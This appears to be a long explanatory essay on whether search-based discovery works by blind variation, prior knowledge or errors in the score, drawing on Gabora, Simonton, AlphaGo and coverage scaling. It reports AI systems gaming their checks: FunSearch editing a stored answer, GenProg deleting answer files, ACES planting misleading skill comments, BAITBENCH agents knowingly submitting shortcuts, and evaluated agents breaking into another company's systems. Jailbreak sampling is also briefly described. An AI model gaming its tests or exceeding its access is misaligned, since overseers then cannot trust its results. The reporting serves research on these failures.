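The psychologist Liane Gabora (2011), in *An Analysis of the ‘Blind Variation and Selective Retention’ Theory of Creativity*, rejects the assumption, shared by Kronfeldner and Simonton, that people try out separate ideas and keep some of them. She argues that remembering one thing can bring to mind another with shared features, even if the person has never connected the two. Creative people therefore produce a few possibilities that are already likelier than chance to suit the task, and don't need many blind guesses.

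Gabora gives the example of a designer who gets stuck trying to invent a chair for relaxing in. The designer goes home, throws small beanbags to a baby, and returns to the drawing the next day. A small beanbag moulds itself to a hand, so a large one could mould itself to a body. The designer now sees the same drawing differently, without having selected among competing chair designs. Gabora calls this process honing. Work on a task changes both the person's idea of the task and their wider understanding, which then changes the next idea. In *Probing the mind behind the (literal and figurative) lightbulb*, she describes ideas that look separate as outward forms of a single conception that gradually becomes more definite.

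This view gives another reading of Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. In one sketch, a mother carries her dead child up a ladder that does not appear in the finished painting. To judge which sketches were steps backwards, Simonton cut 79 figures out of them and asked people to order the figures by progress towards the final work. Gabora doubts that these people would judge similarity as Picasso did. Drawing the ladder may have taught him something about the whole composition, and switching from one part of the painting to another could also look like a step backwards.

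In his published replies, which Gabora quotes, Simonton pointed out that notebooks preserve earlier sketches accurately, so an artist can collect several and choose among them later. He thought honing described either solving routine problems by successive approximation or polishing a discovery already made. Gabora answered that she had meant neither, and that an artist who goes back to an old sketch sees it differently. In their later argument over Thomas Edison's career, Simonton's *So We Meet Again!* returned to backtracking and to whether one can rate ideas as good or bad.

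Simonton is right that picking from saved sketches is still a choice. But if each sketch reshaped the idea behind the next, counting the rejected sketches would do little to explain how Picasso reached the painting.

### A language model's proposals

Gabora's objection applies less well to software that generates many separate programs and scores them all on the same tests, because writing one program does not change the standard for the next. It applies better to a model that revises its earlier attempt, since what it learned from that attempt can shape the new version, although the tests usually stay fixed even then.

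Kronfeldner's distinctions apply more directly. The output of the model that writes sorting functions is far from random in the sense of equal probability, because almost no string of characters of that length is a working program. A programmer could check whether the output is also directed by applying a version of Sober's test and changing what counts as success. If the task is changed from ascending to descending order, a mutation rule that doesn't use the task description will produce descending functions at the same rate as before. A competent language model will produce far more of them because the task now requires them, so its proposals are directed.

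Training on human code guides the model by giving it patterns that worked on other people's problems, much as past selection left the animal with half a wing. A prompt that describes the task also couples what the model writes to the present test, and reinforcement learning on the test scores strengthens this coupling by changing the model itself. Each source of guidance links the model's output to whatever the selector rewards, which may include stored answers.

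A proposal can be guided by prior knowledge and still be unjustified. Brown and colleagues gave a model 250 attempts at each software issue, and it could evidently write many correct fixes that it did not write first. Its training made those fixes likely enough to appear within a few hundred samples, which would not have happened if it had arranged characters at random, but someone still had to run tests to identify the correct ones.

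### Searching without listing whole solutions

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that good problem-solvers mostly don't work by proposing complete solutions and discarding the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store looks for a gap in their calendar, chooses a shop close to where they will be, and leaves the route for later, rather than imagining hundreds of complete trips, each with a time, a shop and a route.

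In problem relaxation, a planner drops most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the answer to narrow the search after restoring the constraints. Suppose a shopping trip has 20 possible times, 5 shops and 10 routes to each shop, which makes 1,000 complete plans. A planner who settles the time first, then the shop, then the route considers at most 20 + 5 + 10 = 35 options if no choice has to be revised. The saving depends on the choices being fairly independent. If the only free hour falls when every nearby shop is closed, the planner has to go back and choose again.

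Route-finding programs also use the answer to a simpler problem to guide their search. In a maze, the simpler problem ignores the walls, so its answer is the straight-line distance to the exit. A standard algorithm called A\* adds this distance to the length of each partial path and extends the path with the lowest total, without having to list every complete path. The straight-line distance is only an estimate, and it can lead the search into a dead end near the exit.

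Wentworth adds that such shortcuts depend more on the surroundings than on the goal. A person with little free time does well to check the calendar first when planning either a holiday or a dentist's appointment, and straight-line distance helps with most road trips. A searcher can therefore have useful guidance for a problem it has never met. This weakens the reply that good hunches are just stored results of earlier trials, because the searcher can work out a particular hunch from the structure of the new problem, even if it learned the general method by trial.

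He accepts that some proposing and discarding remains. In the maze example, relaxation replaces a choice among whole solutions with a series of smaller choices, any of which may turn out wrong and have to be discarded. In Kronfeldner's terms, these choices are strongly directed but still unjustified.

### What good judgement about trials is worth

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much a searcher gains by choosing experiments well. They gave AI models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The person or model under test, the Researcher, could only describe experiments and interpret the results. The same separate AI agent, the Coder, wrote and ran the experiments for everyone, so programming skill could not explain the differences. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful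 AI chip, within an overall limit of 120 hours.

At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt on each was the standard. The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Each of the 20 models tested attempted every problem six times.

| Model | Compute multiplier (best expert = 1) |
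|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.03 |
| o1 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 |

An expert needed only about 7% of o1's computing budget, or just under three hours, to match its final result. Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best expert, but the 95% confidence interval for its multiplier is wide (1.15 to 4.37) because results varied greatly across so few problems. The researchers trust the trend more than any single figure. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results, regardless of computing used, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

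These results support the view that knowledge guides discovery, because changing only the Researcher from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5 changed the computing hours needed to reach a given score by a factor of about 85. However, this multiplier doesn't measure how many ideas were tried, since a researcher can save hours by choosing shorter experiments as well as by running fewer. The multiplier also reflects skill at learning from results, where the models still had weaknesses. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

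A clear score probably helped too. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the data used for practice scores. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The experts the model was measured against had also still seen their scores.

Another test directly measured how much models know about a trial before running it. Models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts, along with previous results from the same attempt, and predicted each experiment's score. Errors were measured relative to the typical change from one score to the next. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least about 0.211, because identical training runs give slightly different results. The models closed about half the gap between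 these two figures. Their experiments are therefore neither blind nor fully justified in advance, and running them still provides information that the models could not work out beforehand.

Better judgement did not lead to radically new methods. A model with web access compared 540 of the AI systems' final submissions with the existing literature. Most of the less efficient attempts adjusted a known recipe, while most of the more efficient ones combined known components in a new way. None of these submissions contained a major component that was new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient attempts or any of the human experts' submissions. Of the human submissions, 20% adjusted known recipes, 72% combined known components, and 8% substantially changed a known component.

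## The view that surprises come from errors in the score

The third view attributes surprises to the selector, whereas the first two attribute them to the generator. A score measures only part of what its designers want, so some candidates do well on that part and badly on the rest. A strong enough search will find such candidates, and the selector will keep them, as it would keep the sorting function that stores ten answers.

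*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same process of optimisation produces both breakthroughs and exploits. Google DeepMind's FunSearch produced both, using a language model to rewrite programs and an automatic evaluator to score them. It found unusually large "cap sets", sets of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line, which gave the biggest improvement in 20 years on a known mathematical bound. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, recalls that FunSearch also found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and changed it to make the task easier.

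A single strategy can be both new and undesirable. Researchers trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils that hold plasma in place in an experimental fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which amazed physicists who had thought this impossible. But it used coils meant for another purpose, which put mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new and asked the researchers not to use it again. The network had no information about mechanical strain, which any engineer would have considered without being told.

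### Why scores leave things out

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe two places where omissions arise. A coding agent revises a program P until an evaluator E accepts it:

E(P, R, M) = pass.

In the formula, R is the list of stated requirements and M is a model of the conditions in which the program will run. The formula does not include what people actually want or the real conditions in which they will use the program. The requirement gap is the difference between R and what people want, and the model gap is the difference between M and the real conditions.

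In the main example, researchers asked an agent to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The agent's program ran six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it stored nothing. The values in the speed test followed a predictable pattern, so the program generated each one when it was requested. The requirements did not include keeping whatever values users supplied, and the speed test used predictable values that real users would not send.

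Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can certify that either gap is closed. People often recognise bad behaviour when they see it but can't state the general rule it breaks. They also change their minds as they use a program, and they can't inspect every situation in advance. A formal proof that a program meets R under every condition in M doesn't show that R and M are right.

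By this argument, a designer can't rule out an omission, but a search won't necessarily find and select an exploit for every omission. The exploit has to be within the search's reach and score at least as well as the intended solutions the search finds. Some tasks also have scores that leave out very little. AlphaGo's Move 37, which astonished Go experts in 2016, came from a program trained to win at Go, which was what its designers wanted, so a surprise doesn't require an error in the score. The third view explains the unwelcome surprises. On this view, a search free enough to find welcome surprises will also find unwelcome ones if the score allows them.

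### Two collections of cases

Most of the evidence for this view consists of stories that researchers used to tell one another at conferences. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published the first large collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They asked for stories on mailing lists for digital evolution, the study of evolution inside computers, and chose 32 of the 90 submissions. Their contributors became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. In some, evolution exploited a badly chosen score or a bug, while in others it found a legitimate solution that the experimenter had not expected or that resembled something in nature.

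Dharna and colleagues wrote their collection as a sequel to the earlier one, extending it to reinforcement learning, language models and AI for science. It has 26 accounts of work by more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented and told by the scientists themselves, and the others come from interviews, blog posts and papers. The collection concentrates on behaviour that appeared while researchers were studying something else, and mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone. The two collections are not fully independent, since Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped write both.

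### Two cases from digital evolution

GenProg repairs programs by evolution. Its generator makes random changes to the faulty code, and its selector counts how many tests each version passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains no numbers out of order. The tests did not check that the output contained the numbers that went in, and anyone looking at the output would have noticed the omission. The ten tests in the earlier sorting example would have caught this, because they compare each output with the correct list.

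In another GenProg experiment, the selector compared each program's output with correct answers kept in text files. One evolved program deleted the files. With the files missing, the selector gave perfect scores to that program and all the others. The sudden run of perfect scores led to a manual inspection, which showed that the programs were still broken.

In the second case, the simulator had a flaw. In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design software that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. The generator varied the software, and the selector ran each version in a simulator and favoured low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect scores almost at once. He found no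 bug in the algorithm. The evolved software was applying enormous forces, and when a force was too large for the computer to store, the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

In both the file-deleting and the aircraft cases, researchers noticed the exploit because its scores were implausibly good. They can detect exploits this way only if they have some idea of how hard the task should be and the exploit scores much better than a legitimate solution would.

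### A NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal

NetHack is a 1987 computer game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. One standard research task is to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The agent receives a reward only when it reaches the Oracle, so it can play for a long time without learning whether it is doing anything right.

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) added a second reward based on a language model's knowledge of the game. They showed the language model pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens," and asked which suggested more progress. They trained a reward model on its answers, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent on both this reward and the reward for finding the Oracle. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations. Their agent succeeded in about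 30% of attempts according to the original paper, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues.

When the researchers examined the agent's play, they saw that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations, which it killed and ate. While a character is hallucinating, the game displays monsters as other creatures. The agent then stayed close to a monster without attacking until the game happened to display it as the Oracle, and the software then declared the task complete.

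The generator here was the agent, whose behaviour changed as it trained, and the selector was the combined reward. The error was in the check for success, which used the character shown on the screen instead of the one actually present. Earlier algorithms had attempted the task with the same fault in place, but none of them found it, and neither did an agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained on the Oracle reward alone. The researchers suspect that the language model's guidance let their agent explore more deeply and meet rarer parts of the game. The error in the score made the exploit possible, but the search also had to be capable enough to reach it.

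Two further experiments complicate this account. The agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle when the researchers reworded the language model's prompt without much changing its meaning. It also found the real Oracle, though less often than it had hallucinated it, when they kept the original prompt but stopped counting success while hallucinating. The agent could therefore have found the intended solution from the start, and a small change in wording was enough to change which solution the search found.

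### A Minecraft agent that collected items it had not made

In Minecraft, players gather materials and craft them into tools. OpenAI researchers wanted an agent that could make a diamond pickaxe, which requires a long chain of simpler items. They trained a model to imitate people playing in online videos, then improved it with reinforcement learning. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) lists rewards that rise along the chain, from 1 point for a crafting table or a wooden pickaxe to 4 for an iron pickaxe and 8 for a diamond pickaxe.

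Because of a display glitch in the game, a player who clicked an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory quickly enough would see the item in the inventory without having made it or being able to use it. The reward function counted the item as obtained, and the agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way. The generator was the imitation model as reinforcement learning altered it, and the selector was the list of item rewards. The gap was that the list rewarded an item's appearance in the inventory, whether or not the item was usable. The problem became visible when the agent stopped progressing, because without a real crafting table it could not make even a wooden pickaxe.

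The exploit depended on which human data the agent started from. It appeared when reinforcement learning began from the model trained on the full range of videos, but not when the researchers first gave that model extra training on the opening minutes of games, in which players constantly make tables and simple tools. The researchers think this version already had a strong enough habit of crafting properly. In the main experiments, the training also gave the agent a penalty, which shrank over time, for moving away from its starting model. Without that penalty, even the early-game version learned to obtain only the four items it could already get, so an agent could easily lose what it had learned from people.

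Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that can already make better tools when it comes across the Minecraft glitch will abandon it, because a fake table earns one point but blocks all the larger rewards that follow. Greater skill would therefore protect against this exploit, whereas it led to the one in NetHack, which earned the whole reward for the task.

### A puzzle generator that misled its labeller

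The last case uses language models in both the generator and the selector. Pourcel and colleagues (2024) built ACES, a system that writes varied programming puzzles. One model, the generator, received a set of target skills and wrote a puzzle and its solution. After the system checked that the code worked, a second model labelled the skills that the puzzle required, choosing from a list of ten. ACES kept an archive with a place for every combination of skills and aimed to fill as many places as possible, so the labelling model was part of the selector.

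In one experiment, the researchers began the archive with only three puzzles. The generator started putting a comment at the top of its code that listed skills the puzzle supposedly needed, but the code underneath was often a simple script that had nothing to do with them. The labeller judged the comment along with the code and copied the skills from the comment, so the archive filled up with what looked like a wide variety of puzzles. Comparing the labels with the code exposed the problem, and the researchers fixed it by showing the labeller only the code.

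The comments may be lies, as Dharna and colleagues call them, but their account doesn't settle it. The generator's instructions already named the target skills, so it may only have repeated them in the comments. Selection would then have kept these puzzles, since a puzzle with the right skills listed at the top would fill an empty place in the archive whatever its code did.

### What the anecdotes cannot count

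The five cases prove that searches sometimes exploit errors in a score, but they can't show how often, because nobody knows how many ordinary runs the collections leave out. Lehman and colleagues describe theirs as a "greatest hits" collection, and people are more likely to submit a story if it is funny or strange. They suggest surveying researchers on how often their results surprise them, but a survey would still depend on people's own reports.

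There may also be a bias in the opposite direction. Researchers usually fix a bug, run the experiment again and report only the final version, so many exploits are never published. Without a count, no one can tell which bias is larger.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) supplies part of the missing count. The researchers gave AI agents three kinds of prediction task, each containing a deliberate shortcut. The agent received training data and a public test table, and had to improve a program's score on the public table. The researchers also kept a hidden table in which the shortcut did not work, so a program that relied on the shortcut would score well on the public table and badly on the hidden one.

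In the first task, each row belonged to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the number to predict was

y = βᵀx + b + noise.

The first term depends on the 50 features x in the row, so a program can learn it legitimately. The second, b, is fixed for each entity and cannot be predicted from the features. Because the same entities appeared in the training and public tables, a program could take a shortcut and estimate b by averaging the entity's training values. The first term accounted for about 40% of the variation in y, b for another 40%, and noise for the rest. A program that used only the features therefore left about 60% of the variation unexplained, while one that also used the shortcut could get close to 20%. The hidden table contained only new entities, which had no training values to average.

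In the second task, each public row had four near-copies in the training table with the same answer, so a program could look the answer up. In the third task, the labels were coin flips. No program could legitimately do better than chance, and the right response was to report that there was nothing to learn.

Seven agents made about 180 runs each, on tables of 100, 10,000 or 100,000 rows. Half the runs used a standard prompt. The other half used the same prompt with an added validity rule against counting any improvement that came from leaked data, duplicates, overlapping entities or a similar shortcut. Two language models judged whether each submitted program was a case of reward hacking, and they agreed on 93.6% of the runs.

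| Agent | Hacking rate, standard prompt | Hacking rate, validity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The rate over both prompts was 57.1%. It was 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips. Kimi's low figure is partly misleading, because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it recorded any, its rate was 46.8%.

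"Hacking" is a harsh word for some of these runs, because averaging by user is a sensible method if the same users will return, and the standard prompt did not mention that the hidden table would contain new users. The judges were also instructed to count ordinary optimisation as hacking if the resulting program failed on the hidden data. The validity rule removes most of this doubt, since it lists overlapping entities and duplicates as invalid, and the rate under the rule was still 54.0%.

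These figures measure how often agents take a shortcut when one is present, not how often real tasks contain one. In preliminary tests, Prasad and colleagues ran five agents on an existing project for improving the training of a small language model, and saw no clear cheating even when they put the agents under pressure. The benchmark results counter the claim that exploits are rare accidents that people happen to remember, but they don't show how often exploits are unforeseen, because the researchers planted every shortcut themselves and knew what to expect.

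### Whether the exploits are blind

The third view concerns the selector, so it is compatible with either account of the generator. Some exploits clearly come from blind variation. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria on self-copying programs that evolve inside a computer. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway. The programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs, which let them pass, and they copied quickly afterwards. Random mutation produced this behaviour and selection kept it, without any plan.

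The agents in *BAITBENCH*, by contrast, often identified the specific shortcut or questioned whether their method was valid. Prasad and colleagues had another language model read what the agents wrote in the 681 runs where both judges found hacking. In 404 of those runs (59.3%), the agent did one or the other: in 291 it described the shortcut as a successful strategy, and in 113 it explicitly questioned the method. In another 225 runs, it expressed only general worries about whether the result would carry over to new data.

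An agent that has noticed the same users in both tables has good reason to expect that averaging by user will raise its score, so the idea is not fully blind in Simonton's revised sense. The shortcuts also matched the data in each task. Agents looked up entities in one and near-copies in another, as one would expect if they had examined each table and worked out what would raise the score. Such proposals are directed by Kronfeldner's standard, because their usefulness is part of the reason they appear.

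This evidence has two weaknesses. The agents' writing includes summaries from the end of a run, so an agent may have tried something, seen the score jump, and only then understood why. In that case the agent might have tried the idea blindly, even though it understood the idea by the time it decided to submit it. The evidence also rests on one language model's reading of the text, and that model, Gemini 3 Flash, was one of the seven agents tested.

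In 282 matched pairs of runs, an agent hacked both with the validity rule and without it. The rule made these agents more likely to admit the problem, but they still submitted the shortcut. Among the pairs with usable text, the agent explicitly called its method invalid in 9.7% of runs without the rule and 26.5% of runs with it.

Agents can also seek out knowledge of the scoring. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR concluded in its August report that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

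## Does wider sampling reach new solutions?

The three views differ on what happens when a search draws more candidates. On Campbell's view, a larger N should keep producing ideas nobody foresaw. A defender of prior knowledge would expect most of the extra samples to repeat what the generator already favours. And if the score contains errors, each extra sample is another chance to draw a candidate that is scored wrongly.

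### Coverage across many tasks

The coverage formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, describes a single task. A benchmark contains many tasks of different difficulty, and putting their average success rate into the formula greatly overestimates coverage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, had an average success rate of 27% per attempt across the problems. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have covered 1 − 0.73^10, or 96%, of them. Calculating coverage from each problem's measured solve rate gives only 61%.

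The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, which the average did not show. Repeated successes on an easy problem add nothing to coverage. If two problems each have a 0.5 chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts solve each with probability 99.9%. If the chances are 0.99 and 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but ten attempts solve the second problem less than 10% of the time, and coverage over the pair is about 55%. Any spread in difficulty around the same average lowers coverage.

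Correct solutions to these problems were rare, but with enough samples coverage reached 98%. Adding a different model helps less than one might hope. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B, so the two models mostly struggle with the same problems.

### Why the average follows a power law

On many benchmarks, each tenfold increase in the number of samples, N, divides the share of unsolved problems by roughly the same factor. This power law is puzzling because the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) that the spread of solve rates near zero across problems explains the difference.

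Let f(p) be the density of problems with solve rate p. The share still unsolved after N attempts is

U(N) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp.

When N is large, only problems with a very small p contribute much, and for those (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np). Suppose that near zero the density has the form f(p) ≈ C p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants and a smaller b means a greater concentration of nearly impossible problems. Then

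U(N) ≈ C ∫₀^∞ p^(b−1) e^(−Np) dp = C Γ(b) N^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for a given b. Schaeffer and colleagues state the result for the negative logarithm of coverage, which nearly equals U(N) once coverage is close to 1. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law, the solve rates must have this shape near zero.

After N attempts, the model has probably solved the problems whose solve rate p is well above 1/N and missed those with p well below it. The unsolved share, U(N), is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/N, which shrinks as N^(−b). If solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and U(N) is exactly 1/(N + 1), which leaves 9% of problems unsolved after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. If b = 0.3, multiplying the number of attempts by ten only halves the unsolved share.

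An exception supports this explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues also studied jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules, sampling many random variants of each harmful request. For most models, the average followed a power law. Llama 3 8B complied with every request within the sampling budget, so it had no tail of nearly impossible requests, and its curve fell faster than any power law.

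A smooth average can hide abrupt changes on individual problems. The search may fail thousands of times on a hard problem before its first success, and the curve for the whole benchmark does not show which problem it will solve next.

### Solutions with zero probability

If p is zero for some share z of the tasks, coverage approaches 1 − z as the search draws more samples. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) call such tasks blind spots in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. They ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the issues, and at least one of eight attempts solved 79.0%. These figures don't show where coverage would level off, because the remaining 21% could be blind spots or issues that need many more attempts.

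No finite run of failures proves that p is zero, so Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, asks only whether successes are frequent enough to turn up within a feasible budget. A solution that appears once in a trillion attempts has a nonzero probability, but sampling is unlikely to find it within such a budget.

The sampling rule can also make a solution unreachable. Many systems use nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) that together reach a set probability, such as 95%, and discards the rest. If every route to a solution needs a discarded token at some step, the solution has zero probability under that rule, even though the model gives it a positive one. Changing the sampling setting may then make the solution reachable.

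### AlphaGo's Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Go players learn to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, recalled that players watching thought the operator had made a mistake.

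Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* puts Move 37's "chance of being used" at 1 in 10,000, without explaining whose estimate this was. It gives the same figure for Lee's famous Move 78 in the fourth game. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) was published before the match, so it contains no figure for Move 37, but it suggests where such a number would come from. AlphaGo used a policy network, trained on 30 million positions from human games, that gave every legal move a probability of being the one a strong human would choose. In tests, the network predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. The 1 in 10,000 is best read as an estimate of this kind, measuring how likely a human was to play the move rather than how likely AlphaGo was to play it.

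The human-move probability was only a starting point for the search. AlphaGo ran many simulated continuations from the current position, and at each step followed the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + n).

P is the probability the policy network gives the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and Q is the average result of those tries. The bonus u first steers the search toward moves that humans like, but it shrinks each time a move is tried, so the choice comes to depend on Q.

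Suppose the constant of proportionality is 100. A conventional move with P = 0.3, 999 visits and an average result of 0.52 has a bonus of 0.03 and a total of 0.55. An unusual move with P = 0.0001 has a bonus of 0.005 after one visit. If that visit returned a result of 0.60, the move's total is 0.605, so the search goes back to it. If further visits confirm the result, the search keeps returning to the move, which can become its most visited move and therefore the one AlphaGo plays. A move with a low P can still be chosen, though its first visit comes later.

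AlphaGo calculated Q from two sources and played best when it weighted them equally. One was a value network's estimate of the winner from the board position, and the other was the result of a fast simulated game played to the end. The value network had learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself. Its estimates could therefore differ from human players' judgement, which is how a search that began with human habits could choose a move that departed from them.

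The hard part of playing Move 37 was evaluating it, although the move is often cited as proof of what wide search can find. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, so a program can list them all. Ten thousand random draws from the policy network would have had a 63% chance of including Move 37, but would have given no reason to prefer it to the others. A search over proofs or programs cannot list every candidate, so the generator has to produce an unusual one before any evaluation can favour it.

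Silver and colleagues also found that their search worked better with a policy network trained on human games than with one trained by reinforcement learning through self-play. The self-play network was the stronger player, winning more than 80% of games between the two. They suggest that the human-trained network worked better in search because people consider a diverse range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

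### Samples that repeat themselves

Language models often repeat the same few ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a model produce 4,000 research ideas on a topic and then removed near-duplicates. About 200 distinct ideas (5%) remained, and later batches contained fewer and fewer new ones.

Models have improved greatly since then, but they still repeat themselves. In *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, Luo, King and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 a thousand times to list five interesting battlefields in world history. The 5,000 answers named only 19 different battlefields, all in Europe and America. Across 50 brainstorming topics, models with higher scores on factual benchmarks gave narrower answers than older ones. The researchers explain that training for a single correct answer concentrates probability on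 the most conventional responses.

They then changed the sampling slightly. Before each new sentence, their program put a random noun at the front of the prompt, as in "Related to FOOD", and forced the sentence to begin with a random three-letter stem. The stem "Tib", for instance, can lead a model brainstorming history topics to Tibetan sky burials. With this change, GPT-5.1 named 1,307 different battlefields, including some in Asia, Africa and Australia. In another test, they ran 100 prompts five times each. All five answers were conceptually distinct 15% of the time with ordinary sampling and 95% of the time with the random words, compared with 82% when different people wrote the answers.

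The weights were the same in both conditions, so the model already contained knowledge of the extra battlefields. Ordinary sampling gave them so little probability that a thousand runs never produced them. This is a difficulty for a simple version of the knowledge view, because a generator's proposals can differ greatly from the knowledge it contains. The result also gives blind variation a modest role, since the random words were unrelated to the merits of any answer and only moved the model away from its usual answers.

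But a different answer is not necessarily better. Luo and colleagues checked that the answers were relevant and left users to judge whether they were useful. They corrected spelling but not facts, because fact-checking tended to turn unusual answers back into conventional ones. Most unusual programs fail, so in a programming task, random words would raise coverage only if some of the new programs worked.

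### Searches that keep unusual candidates

A search that keeps only its highest-scoring candidates soon loses its variety. For example, it discards changes to the sorting function that raise the score only when combined.

Novelty search, developed by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, avoids this by ignoring the score. The researcher chooses a way to describe what each candidate does, such as where a robot ends up in a maze. A candidate's novelty is its average distance from its nearest neighbours in the current population and an archive of earlier candidates. The most novel candidates become parents of the next round. In a maze where the direct route leads into a dead end, a search that rewards closeness to the exit fills the dead end with robots. Novelty search stops rewarding that spot once many robots have reached it, so it explores other parts of the maze and may find the longer route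 to the exit. However, most new behaviour is useless, and in a large space the search can keep finding new behaviours that don't solve the problem.

Quality-diversity methods restore the score but limit who competes with whom. Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, used one of the best known, MAP-Elites, to write short stories about a spy and a politician. The method divides the possibilities into a grid, in this case with genre (from romance to horror) along one side and ending (from happy to tragic) along the other. Each cell holds one story. The loop then repeats four steps:

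1. Pick a story at random from the grid.
2. Have a language model write a new story based on it.
3. Have a language model judge the new story's quality, genre and ending.
4. Put the new story in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a worse story.

Each story competes only with others in its own cell of the grid, so a mediocre horror story with a happy ending can survive even if there are a hundred better romances. Its descendants may be excellent or fall into cells that no other story has reached. After 2,000 rounds, the method had filled the grid with better stories than four alternatives did, including one that kept the 100 highest-quality stories regardless of type. Human readers agreed reasonably well with the model's judgements.

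These methods protect rare candidates only if they differ in ways the designers chose in advance to measure. In a grid of genres and endings, a story with an original narrative voice gets no cell of its own, so it has to beat the other stories in its cell on quality. The labels can also be wrong, as when misleading comments made the archive of programming puzzles look more varied than it was.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds solutions

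Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers makes a language model much more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether it also makes new problems solvable, or only helps the model find solutions with fewer samples than the base model (the version before this training) would have needed.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the dispute by measuring coverage on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after training. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 samples. In one training run, success at the first attempt rose from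 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage with 256 samples fell. The base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve.

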